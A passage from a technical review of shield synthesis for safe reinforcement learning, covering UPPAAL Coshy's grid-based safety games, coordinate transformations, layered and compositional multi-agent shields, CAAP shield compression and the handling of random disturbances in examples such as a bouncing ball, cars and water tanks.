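The first line names the strategy and states the safety property that the ball is never in the state Stop (A[] means "at all times"). The second line defines the grid by dividing velocities from −13 to 13 into 1,300 intervals and heights from 0 to 11 into 550, each 0.02 wide. The ball also has two discrete locations, InAir and Stop, so the grid has 1300 × 550 × 2 = 1,430,000 cells. In the 2023 paper, cells had the same width in every dimension, but Coshy's users can choose a different width for each variable.

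Users can refer to the shield in later queries, just as they can with an exact strategy from UPPAAL Tiga. Brorholt and colleagues demonstrate the whole sequence on the ball. They first ask Stratego to minimise the number of hits without a shield or a penalty for losing the ball. The learned strategy never hits the ball, and all 10,000 test runs end in Stop. They then compute the shield, save it to a file, compress it with a separate program and load it again as "compact_shield". The next query learns a strategy under it:

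```
strategy shielded_efficient = minE(c) [<=120]
    {} -> {v, p} : <> time>=120 under compact_shield
```

Here c counts the hits, and the learner observes only v and p. The resulting strategy hits the ball about 34.6 times in 120 seconds and kept it bouncing in all 10,000 test runs. Choosing at random among the actions the shield allows also kept the ball bouncing in the simulation the paper shows, but with more hits than necessary.

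### How Coshy finds unsafe cells and moves

Step 2 of the algorithm decides which cells contain unsafe states. For the thesis, Brorholt wrote a rule for the ball by hand, based on the boundaries of each cell. Coshy has to handle any condition a user might write, and checking whether a condition holds throughout a cell requires symbolic reasoning, which is not readily available in the tool. Coshy therefore tests the condition at the supporting points and initially treats a cell as safe if the condition holds at all of them.

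This test can miss unsafe states. Suppose a tank must avoid levels between 2.1 and 2.4. If the cell [2, 2.5) has two supporting points, they lie at 2 and just below 2.5. Both are safe, so Coshy would accept the cell. With three points, one lies near 2.25, which is unsafe, so Coshy would reject it. This problem cannot occur if the model has a separate location for accidents, such as the ball's Stop. Each cell belongs to exactly one location, so testing one point gives the correct answer for the whole cell.

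Coshy finds the moves by taking the model's transition for the chosen action, running UPPAAL's simulator until the controller has its next choice, and recording the cell the system is in at that moment. The time between decisions can therefore vary. Brorholt and colleagues tested this on a ball whose player can act after a random interval of 0.05 to 0.1 seconds, and Coshy produced a slightly different shield from the one for a fixed interval.

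Coshy draws random outcomes from the model's probability distributions and lets the user set m. The 2023 code covered the random values systematically, but its developers had to program this for each model. They gave up on automating this in Coshy because UPPAAL models can contain randomness in too many forms.

### Synthesis times

Brorholt and colleagues measured Coshy on four models: the ball; a boost converter, which is a circuit that raises a voltage; a water tank with a pump and a periodically varying outflow; and a random walk. In the random walk, a player has to cover a distance before time runs out and repeatedly chooses between a fast step with a high penalty and a slow step with a low one.

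| Model | Cells | n | m | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 3 | 1 | 218 s |
| Boost converter | 136,800 | 3 | 20 | 1,430 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 4 | 20 | 82 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |

The number of cells alone does not predict computation time well. The boost converter has less than a tenth as many cells as the ball but took more than six times as long. Its actions have widely varying outcomes, so 20 simulations were run from each point instead of one. The extra simulations explain only part of the difference, since each cell took about 70 times as long.

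The formula gives almost the same number of simulations for the ball (25.7 million) and the random walk (25.6 million). The ball still took nearly three times as long, even though half its cells belong to Stop and are unsafe from the start. One likely reason is that each step of the random walk only adds random amounts to a distance and a time, while the ball follows differential equations.

### States outside the grid

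A grid has to end somewhere, but a system may not stay within it. The ball's height and velocity have no obvious upper limits, and a ball falling at nearly 13 m/s can exceed the range in the query before the next decision. Coshy assigns all states outside the grid to one extra cell, which the game can enter but never leave. The user chooses how to treat this cell:

- **Error:** Coshy reports an error if any simulation leaves the grid. This is the default.
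- **Safe:** leaving the grid counts as safe.
- **Unsafe:** leaving the grid counts as unsafe.
- **Automatic:** Coshy tests sample states outside the grid and treats the extra cell as unsafe if any of them violates the safety property.

In the worked example, states outside the grid should be treated as unsafe, because the tank leaves the grid only by running dry or overflowing. The water-tank query in UPPAAL's documentation avoids this choice by using a grid wider than the safe range. The level must stay between 0 and 10, but the grid runs from −1 to 11, so a small overflow ends in an ordinary cell that Coshy can classify as unsafe.

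For the ball, the automatic option is too cautious. Coshy tests states the ball may never reach, such as a height of 22 and a velocity of 26 in the location Stop. Since any state in Stop is unsafe, Coshy treats everything outside the grid as unsafe, and the shield forbids the player to hit a fast ball because it might leave the grid. Choosing "safe" instead gives a more permissive shield.

The "safe" option needs a justification from outside the tool, because the game ends once the system leaves the grid. The game therefore misses cases where the real system can return to the grid in a state from which an accident is unavoidable. Treating the exit as safe is reasonable for a ball that leaves the grid at high speed, because it still has plenty of energy when it returns. It would be wrong for a car that leaves the grid because its speed is too high and re-enters it while braking just behind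 another car.

In the thesis, Brorholt allowed both actions everywhere outside the grid and found suitable limits for the grid by trial. The grid was large enough when the cells near its side and top edges also allowed both actions.

### Variables left out of the grid

Each additional variable multiplies the number of cells, so users have good reason to leave variables out. But a simulation needs a value for every variable in the model, so Coshy starts every simulation with the omitted variables set to their values in the model's initial state.

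Omitting a variable is harmless if the variable does not affect safety, as with the count of hits, or if it always has the same value when the controller acts. For example, the ball model has a clock that measures the time since the last decision, but this clock is always at zero when the player chooses again. Omitting any other variable can make the shield unsound, and the documentation warns that it may produce an invalid strategy.

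Suppose the tank from the worked example has a second inlet that the controller cannot operate. When open, this inlet adds 1 unit between decisions, so filling raises the level by 3.5 in total and draining lowers it by only 0.5. If the inlet is closed in the initial state and the user leaves it out of the grid, Coshy starts every simulation with the inlet closed. If the inlet also stays closed until the next decision, Coshy produces the same shield as before, which below 1.5 allows only filling. But when the inlet is open, filling from 0.5 or above overflows the tank, so between 0.5 and 1.5 the only action the shield allows causes an accident.

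Increasing n or m would not help, because every additional simulation would also start with the inlet closed. No single initial value is cautious for both filling and draining, since an open inlet is the worst case for filling and a closed one for draining.

Including the inlet in the grid raises the number of cells from 8 to 16, all of them safe. The shield is unchanged when the inlet is closed, but when it is open, the shield allows only filling at levels below 0.5 and only draining at levels of 0.5 and above. The controller must be able to observe whether the inlet is open, since the safe action at a level of 1 depends on it.

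## Choosing and refining the partition

A partition can be so coarse that the safety game has no safe cells, even though the system is easy to keep safe. One cause, shown by the tank in the previous section, is that two levels that need opposite actions share a cell. The other cause is that the opponent can place the system anywhere in its current cell before each move. The opponent can therefore combine real moves into paths that no single trajectory follows.

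### An oscillator that never hits anything

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, give an example with only one action, which does nothing. A point circles the origin of a plane according to x′ = y and y′ = −x. In one control period of 1.2 time units it turns clockwise by 1.2 radians, about 69 degrees, so its new position is approximately

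(0.36x + 0.93y, −0.93x + 0.36y).

A disc-shaped obstacle is centered at the origin. The point's distance from the origin never changes, so a point that starts outside the obstacle never hits it.

The grid runs from −2 to 2 in both dimensions and has 16 cells of width 1. If the obstacle touches only the four cells around the origin, those cells are unsafe from the start. The first pass removes the eight cells that share a side with them, and the second removes the four corners, leaving no safe cells.

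The problem appears in the corner cells. From (1.1, 1.1), at a distance of 1.56 from the origin, the point moves to (1.42, −0.63). The opponent can then replace this state with any other in the same cell, such as (1, −0.05), which is only 1.00 from the origin. The next turn takes the point to (0.32, −0.95), in a cell that the obstacle touches. The oscillator can make each of these moves, but never one after the other. Extra supporting points would not help, because they can only add moves to the game.

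In the exact game, no rectangular grid, however fine, has a safe cell within a distance of 2 from the origin, although Brorholt and colleagues remark that a finer grid could still give a shield for this example. A turn of 1.2 radians is not a rational fraction of a full circle, so the point eventually visits every cell whose interior its circle crosses. If one of these cells is safe, they all must be. But they also contain states slightly closer to the origin, on smaller circles that cross further cells, and those cells must be safe too. Repeating the argument leads inward to the obstacle, so none of the cells can be safe. A sampled game might have safe cells in this region, but only because the simulations missed moves.

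### Changing coordinates

The grid works if its cells follow the motion. Brorholt and colleagues describe each state by its angle and its distance from the origin instead of by x and y. Each cell is a piece of a ring, and every move stays within the ring. The opponent can shift the point inside its cell but cannot move it into a ring closer to the obstacle. Only the cells that touch the obstacle are unsafe, and the first pass removes no others.

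Nobody has to rewrite the system's equations for this. Let f be the map from the original coordinates to the new ones. For each supporting point in the new grid and each action, the algorithm

1. maps the point back to the original coordinates;
2. runs the ordinary simulator until the next decision;
3. maps the end state forward with f;
4. records a move to the cell that contains the result.

The soundness theorem for ordinary grids also holds for the new cells. If a shield is safe in the exact game over these cells, then the original system stays safe when it starts in a state that f maps into a safe cell and, in each state s, takes only actions the shield allows in the cell of f(s). The proof is the same, and it does not cover sampled shields either.

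The map f need not be invertible, but the method loses precision if it isn't. Suppose we describe the bouncing ball by its energy and height. A ball with an energy of 60 joules per kilogram at a height of 5 metres has a speed of 4.7 m/s, but it may be rising or falling. A hit sends the rising ball down at more than 8 m/s and has no effect on the falling one. The algorithm has to simulate both, and an action is safe only if it is safe for both. With these coordinates, Brorholt and colleagues found that every cell was unsafe.

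The paper's definition of an initially safe cell is also too weak for maps that merge states. It counts a new cell as safe if every point in the cell corresponds to some safe state, even if an unsafe state corresponds to the same point. If f sent all states to a single point, the only cell would count as safe and the shield would allow everything. The theorem requires the stricter condition that f maps only safe states into the cell. Invertible maps, which all three case studies use, meet this condition automatically.

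### A satellite, a ball and a pole

| Model | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | angle, distance | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | energy, velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | angle, adjusted angular velocity | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

The satellite is the oscillator with three actions, so every 0.05 time units it can continue on its circle or move 1% inward or outward. It must avoid several discs and stay within a distance of 2 from the centre. In the original coordinates, the shield marks a broad area around the central disc as unsafe, although the satellite could circle there forever. Polar coordinates remove this error. The other discs still require fairly small cells, because each has a tail of states behind it from which continuing ahead leads to a collision.

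For the ball, the useful quantity is energy, 9.81p + v²/2 for a mass of one kilogram, which stays constant in free fall. On a grid of heights and velocities, the opponent can take a little energy from the ball every tenth of a second by shifting it within its cell, so the cells have to be tiny. On a grid of energies and velocities, only a bounce or a hit can move the ball to a different energy interval. Velocity is still necessary because energy alone does not determine whether the ball is high enough to hit.

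Users can apply the same idea in UPPAAL Coshy by adding both maps to the model as functions. The model calls the inverse map just after the controller acts and f just before the next choice. In the Coshy paper, Brorholt and colleagues used this method to compute a 1,300-cell shield for the ball in 5 seconds, compared with 218 seconds on the ordinary grid.

The cart-pole is a pole hinged on a cart, and a controller pushes the cart left or right every 0.02 seconds to keep the pole within 0.2095 radians (12 degrees) of upright. Brorholt and colleagues knew of no conserved quantity that would help here, so they derived a map from a failed attempt. A grid of 20 × 20 cells over the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω has no safe cells once the computation finishes. They therefore stopped after three steps. The cells that remained were guaranteed safe for only three decisions, but they already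 had roughly the right shape: a curved band between the states where only "left" is safe and those where only "right" is. Brorholt and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial to the middle of the band,

p(θ) = −141.7θ³ − 4.55θ,

and replaced ω by ω − p(θ), which straightens the band. In the new coordinates, 20 × 20 cells were enough.

These comparisons are approximate because Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye to make the plotted shields look similar. Neither shield is more permissive than the other in any of the three pairs. The smaller shields did not hurt learning. When the agent learned in the original coordinates, the satellite's return, which counts visits to a moving target, was 1.50 under the transformed shield, 0.79 under the ordinary one and 1.12 without a shield. The ball's cost was 36.6 under the transformed shield and 37.6 under the ordinary one.

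The main difficulty is finding the map. The maps for the satellite and the ball came from physics, but the procedure for the cart-pole relied on looking at a two-dimensional plot. A general method is left to future work.

### Grids with several cell sizes

Another approach keeps the coordinates and varies the cell size, because precision matters mostly near obstacles and at the edge of the safe set. In two dimensions, halving the width of every cell quadruples the number of cells. Halving the width of only the cells along a boundary curve roughly doubles the number along the curve and leaves the other cells unchanged.

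The controller in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Incrementally Stable Switched Systems Using Multiscale Symbolic Models* (Girard, Gössler and Mouelhi, 2016) chooses an action and how long to apply it before deciding again. The longer the action, the coarser the grid on which it ends. The algorithm searches forward from the initial states, tries the longest actions first, and computes a transition only when the search needs it.

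On a boost converter, with seven durations from 0.5 to 32 seconds, this reduced the number of states from 936,000 to 6,000 and the computing time from 9.2 to 0.6 seconds. The controller could keep the circuit safe starting from 92% of the initial states, compared with 93% on the uniform grid. It never used an action longer than 4 seconds. The number of states and the computing time still grow quickly with the number of dimensions. When the task was heating a building, going from three rooms to five raised the number of states from 2,000 to over a million and the computing time from 0.2 to 312 seconds.

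Two features limit the method's use for shields. It requires incremental stability, meaning that trajectories from different starting points converge if the controller takes the same actions at the same times. It also keeps only the longest safe actions in each state, so a learning agent would lose many shorter safe actions.

Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications*, do without incremental stability and allow bounded disturbances. They stack several grids, or layers. Each layer has cells twice as wide as the layer below and twice the time between decisions. The algorithm stores a candidate safe set on the finest grid and proceeds as follows:

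1. Start with all the finest cells that lie entirely within the safe states.
2. In the coarsest layer, take every cell that lies inside the candidate set and compute its moves. Keep the cell if some action always leads back into the candidate set.
3. Go down one layer. Compute moves only for cells in the candidate set that no coarser layer has kept, and again keep those with a suitable action.
4. Repeat step 3 down to the finest layer.
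5. Combine the kept cells from all layers into a new candidate set. If it equals the old one, stop. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new set, reusing the moves already computed.

In each state, the controller then uses the largest kept cell that contains it.

Step 5 lets a cell in one layer count as safe because it has an action that leads to safe cells in another. For example, a coarse cell may have an action that leads to a narrow passage beside an obstacle, where only small cells are safe. The candidate set includes those small cells, so the algorithm can keep the coarse one. An earlier version ran each layer to completion separately, so it could keep a coarse cell only if the cell had an action that led only to safe coarse cells. On a test in which a point circles among obstacles, the new algorithm took half as long.

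Hsu and colleagues prove that the result is sound and that its safe set includes the whole safe set computed on the finest grid alone. On the boost converter, whose finest grid has 640,000 cells, cells from the two coarsest of six layers covered most of the safe set. Each cell in the coarsest layer replaces 1,024 of the finest cells. Layers from the eighth on contained no safe cells, so adding them did not help.

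Ivanova and Girard, in *Lazy safety controller synthesis with multi-scale adaptive-sampling abstractions of nonlinear systems*, also combine several scales with a forward search, which limits the computation to states the system can reach. Brorholt and colleagues suggest layered grids and on-the-fly transitions as possible extensions of their method, but Coshy implements neither.

### Refinement from data and by gradient descent

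In *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2025) keep the cells fixed and refine the moves between them as new measurements arrive. They assume known limits on the noise and a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how strongly a change in the starting state can affect the end state. For example, if the constant is 2 and there is no noise, a run from 1 to 3.5 means that a run from 1.1 must end between 3.3 and 3.7.

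Sağlam and colleagues' game begins with every move the data cannot exclude. New data can only remove moves, and their algorithm updates the previous solution instead of solving the game again. Coshy begins with no moves, and simulations can only add them. Stopping early therefore makes Sağlam and colleagues' controller too cautious, but makes Coshy's shield too permissive.

The required constant does not exist for many hybrid systems. For example, two balls may start in almost the same state, but one bounces just before the next decision and the other just after it. At the decision, the first ball is rising at 8 m/s and the second is falling at nearly 10 m/s. Starting them closer together does not shrink this difference in velocity.

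*$S^3$* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) keeps the number of cells fixed and moves the boundaries between them. It scores a partition by how far paths in the finite model can stray from real trajectories, and uses gradient descent to reduce a smooth approximation of this score. For any choice of boundaries, it uses the system's derivatives to bound the possible successors of each cell, so the model includes every move the real system can make. Each boundary still runs across the whole grid, so narrowing the cells in one place narrows them along an entire row or column.

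Their method applies to a system whose controller is already known and whose next state is a smooth, deterministic function of the current one. A shield has to be built before the agent has learned its policy, so the controller is not yet known. Bounces are also not smooth, and the ball's bounces are not deterministic. Neither paper refines a grid whose transitions are computed by plain simulation.

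### Whether smaller cells make a sampled shield safer

In the exact game, the partition affects only how much the shield permits. Splitting existing cells cannot shrink the safe set, because the actions permitted in a safe cell still take each of its parts to parts of safe cells. But a smaller width does not always split the existing cells. For the tank, cells of width 0.5 work and cells of width 0.4 fail. The cell [1.2, 1.6) contains levels that need filling and levels that need draining, and five passes remove all ten cells. Halving a width that works is therefore safer than choosing an arbitrary smaller one.

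For a sampled shield, cell size also affects which moves the simulations find. Halving the cell width brings the supporting points closer together, as does adding points to the existing cells. In two dimensions, a cell with 5 × 5 points has the same spacing as four half-width cells with 3 × 3 points each, and it needs 25 simulations per action instead of 36. The larger cell also makes the shield more cautious, because the shield forbids an action throughout the cell if any of the 25 simulations ends in an unsafe cell. With the smaller cells, the shield would forbid the action only in those that contain the simulation's starting point.

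Smaller cells also increase the number of moves the simulations must find. Suppose a disturbance spreads the end states evenly over a width of 1, and the algorithm runs 20 simulations from a supporting point. If the end states fall into two cells of width 0.5, the chance of missing a particular cell is about one in a million. If they fall into ten cells of width 0.1, the chance is 12%, and on average the simulations miss more than one of the ten. Most misses do no harm, because a neighbouring cell leads to the same verdict, but they matter when the simulations miss every unsafe cell among the possible successors.

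Coarse cells can hide such errors. The shield treats a partly dangerous cell as entirely unsafe, which gives it a margin of up to one cell width. If a disturbance carries the system slightly further than in any simulation, the system may land in this margin rather than in real danger. Refining the partition makes a sampled shield more permissive but shrinks the margin, which leaves less room for error.

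Changing coordinates avoids small cells but leaves larger gaps between starting states. In Coshy's energy grid for the ball, each energy interval is 4 joules per kilogram wide, or 41 centimetres of height at a given velocity. With three supporting points per dimension, neighbouring points are about 20 centimetres apart in height, compared with 1 centimetre on the ordinary grid. The wider spacing is harmless in free flight, where energy is constant, but may not be around a bounce or a hit. The 2024 paper compares the costs and rewards of the learned controllers but does not estimate how often the shielded systems became unsafe.

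Layered refinement would need a change to work with sampled moves. Hsu and colleagues compute bounds that include every real move, so a coarse cell that passes the test in step 2 has a proven safe action for the current candidate set, and the finer layers can skip it. With simulations, a coarse cell may pass because the runs from its few supporting points didn't include the dangerous move. The finer layers would skip that cell too, so the algorithm would never find the mistake. A sampled version would have to spend some of its simulations on cells it already considers safe, including cells far from the apparent boundary.

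## Shields for many variables and for small devices

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per variable, a grid has 10,000 cells for two variables and 10¹² for six. With three supporting points per variable, the number of points in each cell also grows, from 9 for two variables to 729 for six. For two actions and one simulation per point, the total rises from 180,000 simulations to about 1.5 × 10¹⁵. Even at the speed of the bouncing ball's simulator, which takes about 1.2 seconds per million runs, this would take 55 years. At one byte per cell, the finished shield would take up a terabyte. Changing coordinates can make a coarser grid sufficient, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

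Splitting a system into parts and giving each part its own small shield avoids most of this computation. Merging cells afterwards saves only memory, because the full grid has to be built first.

### One shield per car

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) compute a separate shield for each agent in a multi-agent system. One of their examples is a line of cars. The front car drives at random. Each of the others chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² once a second and must keep the gap to the car in front between 0 and 200 metres. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so cars can reverse. If two cars collide, they stop and their agents lose control of them.

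A line of ten cars has 19 variables: ten speeds and nine gaps. Each car is an agent that observes only its own speed, the speed of the car in front, and the gap between them. Its local shield uses a model with only these three variables. The model includes every move that is possible from some state of the whole system under some combination of the other agents' actions. An observation counts as safe only if every state that matches it is safe. If every agent has such a shield, the shields together keep the whole system safe, and the agents don't need to communicate while driving.

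Such shields often do not exist. Car 2 cannot stop car 1 from hitting it from behind. After such a collision, car 2 stands still and can do nothing if car 3 reverses into it or drives more than 200 metres away. Letting car 2 observe the gap behind it would not help. Only car 1, which has no car behind it, can have a local shield without further assumptions.

Brorholt and colleagues solve this problem as drivers do, by assuming that the car behind will brake. Car 1's shield prevents car 1 from hitting car 2, so the model for car 2 can leave out collisions from behind. Car 2 then has a local shield too, which in turn protects car 3.

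### The assume-guarantee argument

In general, the agents have an order from 1 to n, and agent i has its own safety property φᵢ. The properties together must imply safety for the whole system. The shield for agent i comes from four steps:

1. Take the model of the whole system.
2. Remove every move that the most permissive shield for φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁ forbids.
3. Reduce the model to the variables and actions of agent i.
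4. Compute a shield that enforces φᵢ in the reduced model.

The proof is by induction on the order of the agents. Agent 1's shield relies on no other agent, so φ₁ holds. Now suppose the first i − 1 shields enforce their properties. Together they allow only moves that the most permissive shield for these properties also allows, so every move the real system makes is in agent i's model. Agent i's shield is safe against all moves in that model, so φᵢ holds as well.

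The exact shield is too large to compute, but step 2 needs only a cautious approximation of it, because the proof still works if the model keeps some moves that the exact shield would forbid. For the cars, leaving out rear collisions is enough.

Someone still has to choose the properties. Brorholt and colleagues call this an art and leave its automation to future work.

### Why the assumptions must not form a circle

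*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1.

Suppose each agent's property is that the two agents never both choose 1, and each shield assumes the other agent's property holds. The model for agent 1 then contains no move in which both choose 1, so agent 1's shield allows it to choose 1. The same is true for agent 2. Both shields are correct under their assumptions, but together they allow both agents to choose 1.

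If the agents are ordered, agent 1's shield makes no assumptions and allows only 0. Agent 2's shield can then rely on agent 1 choosing 0, so it allows both choices. The result is safe, but it excludes the safe combination in which agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. If that combination earns the most reward, agent 2 should come first. If neither shield relied on the other, both agents could choose only 0.

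Circular assumptions can be sound under stricter conditions. A fixed order can break the circularity, and so can induction over time, as *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) points out. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses induction for two controllers that depend on each other. The induction requires that if one controller has kept its guarantee up to now, the other's assumption holds for one more step. The two agents above fail this condition because each relies on what the other does in the same step.

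Adalat and colleagues allow circular assumptions by checking all the agents' properties at once. Their algorithm keeps a state only if it can give each agent a set of allowed actions such that every combination of these actions leads to another state it keeps. In the example, it can certify the promise that agent 2 always chooses 0, which frees agent 1 to choose 1. However, this computation runs over the state of the whole system and a monitor for each agent's property, so it loses the main advantage of the ordered method, in which no computation needs all the variables.

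### Hours against seconds

The table compares a single shield for the whole system with separate shields, as Brorholt and colleagues measured them.

| System | Single shield | Separate shields |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cars, gaps up to 50 m | 78 min | 3 s |
| 3 cars, gaps up to 200 m | stopped after 12 h, under 3% done | 6.5 s |
| 10 cars, gaps up to 200 m | out of reach | 6.5 s |
| Chemical plant, 10 units | out of reach | under 1 s |

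At the same pace, the computation they stopped would have taken more than two weeks. Computing separate shields takes no longer for ten cars than for three, because all the cars observe the same kinds of variables and one shield works for all. A line of very different vehicles would need several shields, but the computing time would grow only in proportion to the number of shields.

The chemical plant has a less regular structure. Each of its ten units has a storage tank and three inlets, which an agent opens or closes every half second. Material flows from unit to unit at a random 2.15 to 3.15 litres per second, and two consumers draw from the last units. No tank may reach 50 litres, and units 9 and 10 must not run dry. Unit 9 alone cannot ensure that it won't run dry, because its one outside supplier delivers less than the consumer may demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore extend this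 requirement to every unit. Units 1 to 3 can meet it with their outside suppliers, units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and so on down the plant. Two different shields are enough, one for units with one outlet and one for units with two.

The guarantees also simplify learning. Once rear collisions are impossible, a car cannot affect the car in front of it. The agents can therefore learn one after another, starting with the car just behind the randomly driven one, so that each later agent learns behind cars whose behaviour no longer changes. In the plant, learning starts with unit 10 and works back towards unit 1.

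For ten cars, the cost is the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds. Agents that learned in this order reached a cost as low as 26,435 (an average gap of about 29 metres), compared with 71,871 (about 80 metres) for random choices among the allowed actions. A single learner that controlled all nine cars under the same shields did little better than random choice, however long it trained. MAPPO, a deep-learning method for several agents, had no shield and received a penalty for unsafe states. Its best cost was 16,854 (about 19 metres), but its cars drove close enough to risk crashing. Many of its test runs ended in violations. In the plant, learning in order gave the lowest cost, 172, compared with 292 for the single learner and 291 for MAPPO.

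These results don't show how much the separate shields reduce performance. A single shield might allow useful combinations of actions that the separate shields forbid, but there is no single shield for ten cars to compare them with.

### When the local shields come from sampling

The theorem covers finite models that contain every possible move, and Brorholt and colleagues name continuous systems as future work. With sampled shields, a single missed transition can undermine several guarantees. Suppose the simulations for car 1 miss a dangerous case and car 1 hits car 2. The model for car 2 contains no such collision, so its shield does not cover it. Car 2 stands still while car 3 drives on, and the gap between them passes 200 metres. This violates φ₂ too, and the shield for car 3 depends on φ₂.

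A weaker, probabilistic version of the argument still holds. When the first property fails (or the lowest-numbered one, if several fail at once), everything its shield relied on was still true, so the error lies in that shield. If each of nine shields causes such a first failure in at most 0.1% of runs, the whole system fails in at most 0.9% of runs. This bound applies even if all the cars use the same shield and share its errors. But the 0.1% must be correct for the way the neighbouring cars actually drive. A test behind a randomly driven car could miss an error that occurs only behind a car with a learned policy.

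Sampling also makes the local models harder to build. The theorem requires a model that includes a move if any values of the unobserved variables allow it. But UPPAAL Coshy starts every simulation with the variables omitted from the query at their initial values, so a query that lists only one agent's variables does not generally produce the required model.

In the plant, the guarantees remove part of this problem. A supplier that never runs dry delivers the same range of flows at any level, so a unit's model can ignore how full the supplier is. The model must still include the customers' inlets, because the level in a unit with two outlets falls fastest when both customers draw from it and rises fastest when neither does. A sampled model needs all four combinations of open and closed inlets at every supporting point. If the simulator opened each inlet at random half the time, one simulation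 per point would have a 75% chance of missing any given combination. Trying each combination in turn would avoid this.

### Merging cells into larger boxes

A shield on a fine grid is a long table, and a controller in a car or a pump may have too little memory to store it. Brorholt and colleagues developed CAAP ("Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings") to shrink the shield. It merges neighbouring cells, which mostly allow the same actions, into larger boxes called regions, and stores the result as a decision tree.

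CAAP starts from a cell that no finished region covers and tries to enlarge it, one dimension at a time, up to the next cell boundary. The enlarged region must satisfy three rules:

1. All the cells in it have the same set of allowed actions.
2. It does not overlap any finished region.
3. If it covers only part of an original box, the rest of that box is still a single box.

If an extension breaks one of the first two rules, CAAP undoes it and stops extending in that dimension. If it breaks the third, CAAP first tries extending further in the same dimension, to cover the damaged box completely. When no dimension is left to extend, the region is finished and CAAP moves on to another cell.

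The third rule prevents the number of regions from growing. Cutting a corner out of a box leaves an L-shape, which takes two boxes to cover. This cannot happen on a regular grid, because each extension takes in whole cells. The rule matters when the input is a tree whose boxes already differ in size.

In the earlier tank example, the shield has eight cells and allows only filling below 1.5 and only draining from 1.5 up. CAAP merges the lower three cells into one region and the upper five into another, so the tree needs a single test, "level < 1.5". Including the second inlet gives 16 cells, which CAAP merges into four regions. The tree then tests whether the inlet is open before comparing the level with 0.5 or 1.5.

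| Model | Cells | Regions | Cells per region | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 481 | 53 s |
| Boost converter | 136,800 | 571 | 240 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 667 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 7 | 0.1 s |

The ball's figure somewhat exaggerates the benefit of grouping cells into regions, because half of the ball's cells belong to the location Stop, where no action is safe, and could form a single region. The other half still averages about 240 cells per region.

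The table gives the number of regions, not leaves. A tree can need more leaves than there are regions because its first test divides the whole state space, including any regions that lie across the dividing line. CAAP does not always find the smallest number of regions. It chooses the next dimension at random and never revises a finished region, which keeps it fast.

### An exact copy, with the same errors

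Merging does not change which actions the shield allows in any state, so a safety test of the original shield also applies to the compact one. If a missed transition led the original to allow an unsafe action in some cell, the compact shield allows it there too.

A tree fitted to data offers no such assurance. Brorholt and colleagues write that earlier work on storing strategies as decision trees focuses on approximating tables. A fitting algorithm can reproduce a table exactly if it keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one set of actions, but it often stops earlier to keep the tree small. Suppose 990 of 1,000 cells allow both actions and the other ten require a hit. A single-leaf tree that allows both actions everywhere is right for 99% of the cells but wrong for the only ten where the shield would have intervened.

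## How random disturbances are treated

The safety game records which moves a system can make, but not how likely they are. The ball may lose 3% of its speed in a bounce, or 15%, and the shield's designer must decide which outcomes the shield has to withstand. The exact form of the game covers all of them, while UPPAAL Coshy covers only those that occur in a limited number of random simulations. Probabilistic shields allow a stated risk of an accident, so they need the probabilities that the game omits.

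### Chance as an opponent

In the exact game, the opponent may choose any outcome with a positive probability density, including the worst possible bounce at every landing. The resulting shield depends only on the range of the disturbances. It still works if the ball's losses cluster near 15%, or if one bad bounce makes the next more likely, as long as no bounce loses more than 15%. This makes the shield cautious, because it blocks an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident just as it blocks one that is likely to cause an accident.

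A program can simulate only finitely many outcomes, and in 2023 Brorholt and colleagues described two ways to choose them. One is to treat each random quantity as an extra dimension and try evenly spaced values, such as four bounce factors between 0.85 and 0.97. With 16 supporting points per cell, this takes 64 simulations per action. In the random walk, each step has a random distance and a random duration, so trying four values of each multiplies the number of simulations by 16. Even spacing ignores the probabilities, which is an advantage here because the program always tries the extreme values and tries unlikely values as reliably as likely ones.

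The other way is to simulate only a known worst case, such as the bounce that loses the most speed. This takes one simulation per supporting point, but it requires knowing which outcome is worst. An outcome at the end of the range is a valid worst case if the controller can do at least as well after every other outcome.

The random walk meets this condition. Its player must cover a distance of 1 before time 1, so the worst step covers the least distance and takes the most time. A player who is further ahead with more time left can copy the choices of one who is behind. If both meet the same disturbances, the player who was ahead stays ahead.

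For the ball, the argument is only approximate. After a worse bounce, the ball is lower and rises more slowly than after a better one, until its next hit or landing. But the ball lands at a different time in each case, and the one with slightly more energy might later come within reach just after one of the player's decisions instead of just before.

Other systems have more than one worst case. If an oil tank must neither overflow nor run dry, low consumption is the worst case for overflow and high consumption is the worst case for running dry. The worst outcome can also lie between the extremes. Suppose an action moves a robot forward by a random distance between 1 and 3 metres, and the robot must not stop between 1.9 and 2.1 metres ahead. Both extremes are safe, but if all distances are equally likely, a tenth of the outcomes are unsafe. Testing five evenly spaced distances from 1 to 3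 metres would reveal the danger because one of them is 2 metres, but testing four would miss it.

### Drawing outcomes at random

Coshy instead runs the simulation m times from each supporting point, with UPPAAL's simulator drawing the outcomes. This works for any model the simulator can run, including those where jumps occur at random times and the number of random values per period varies.

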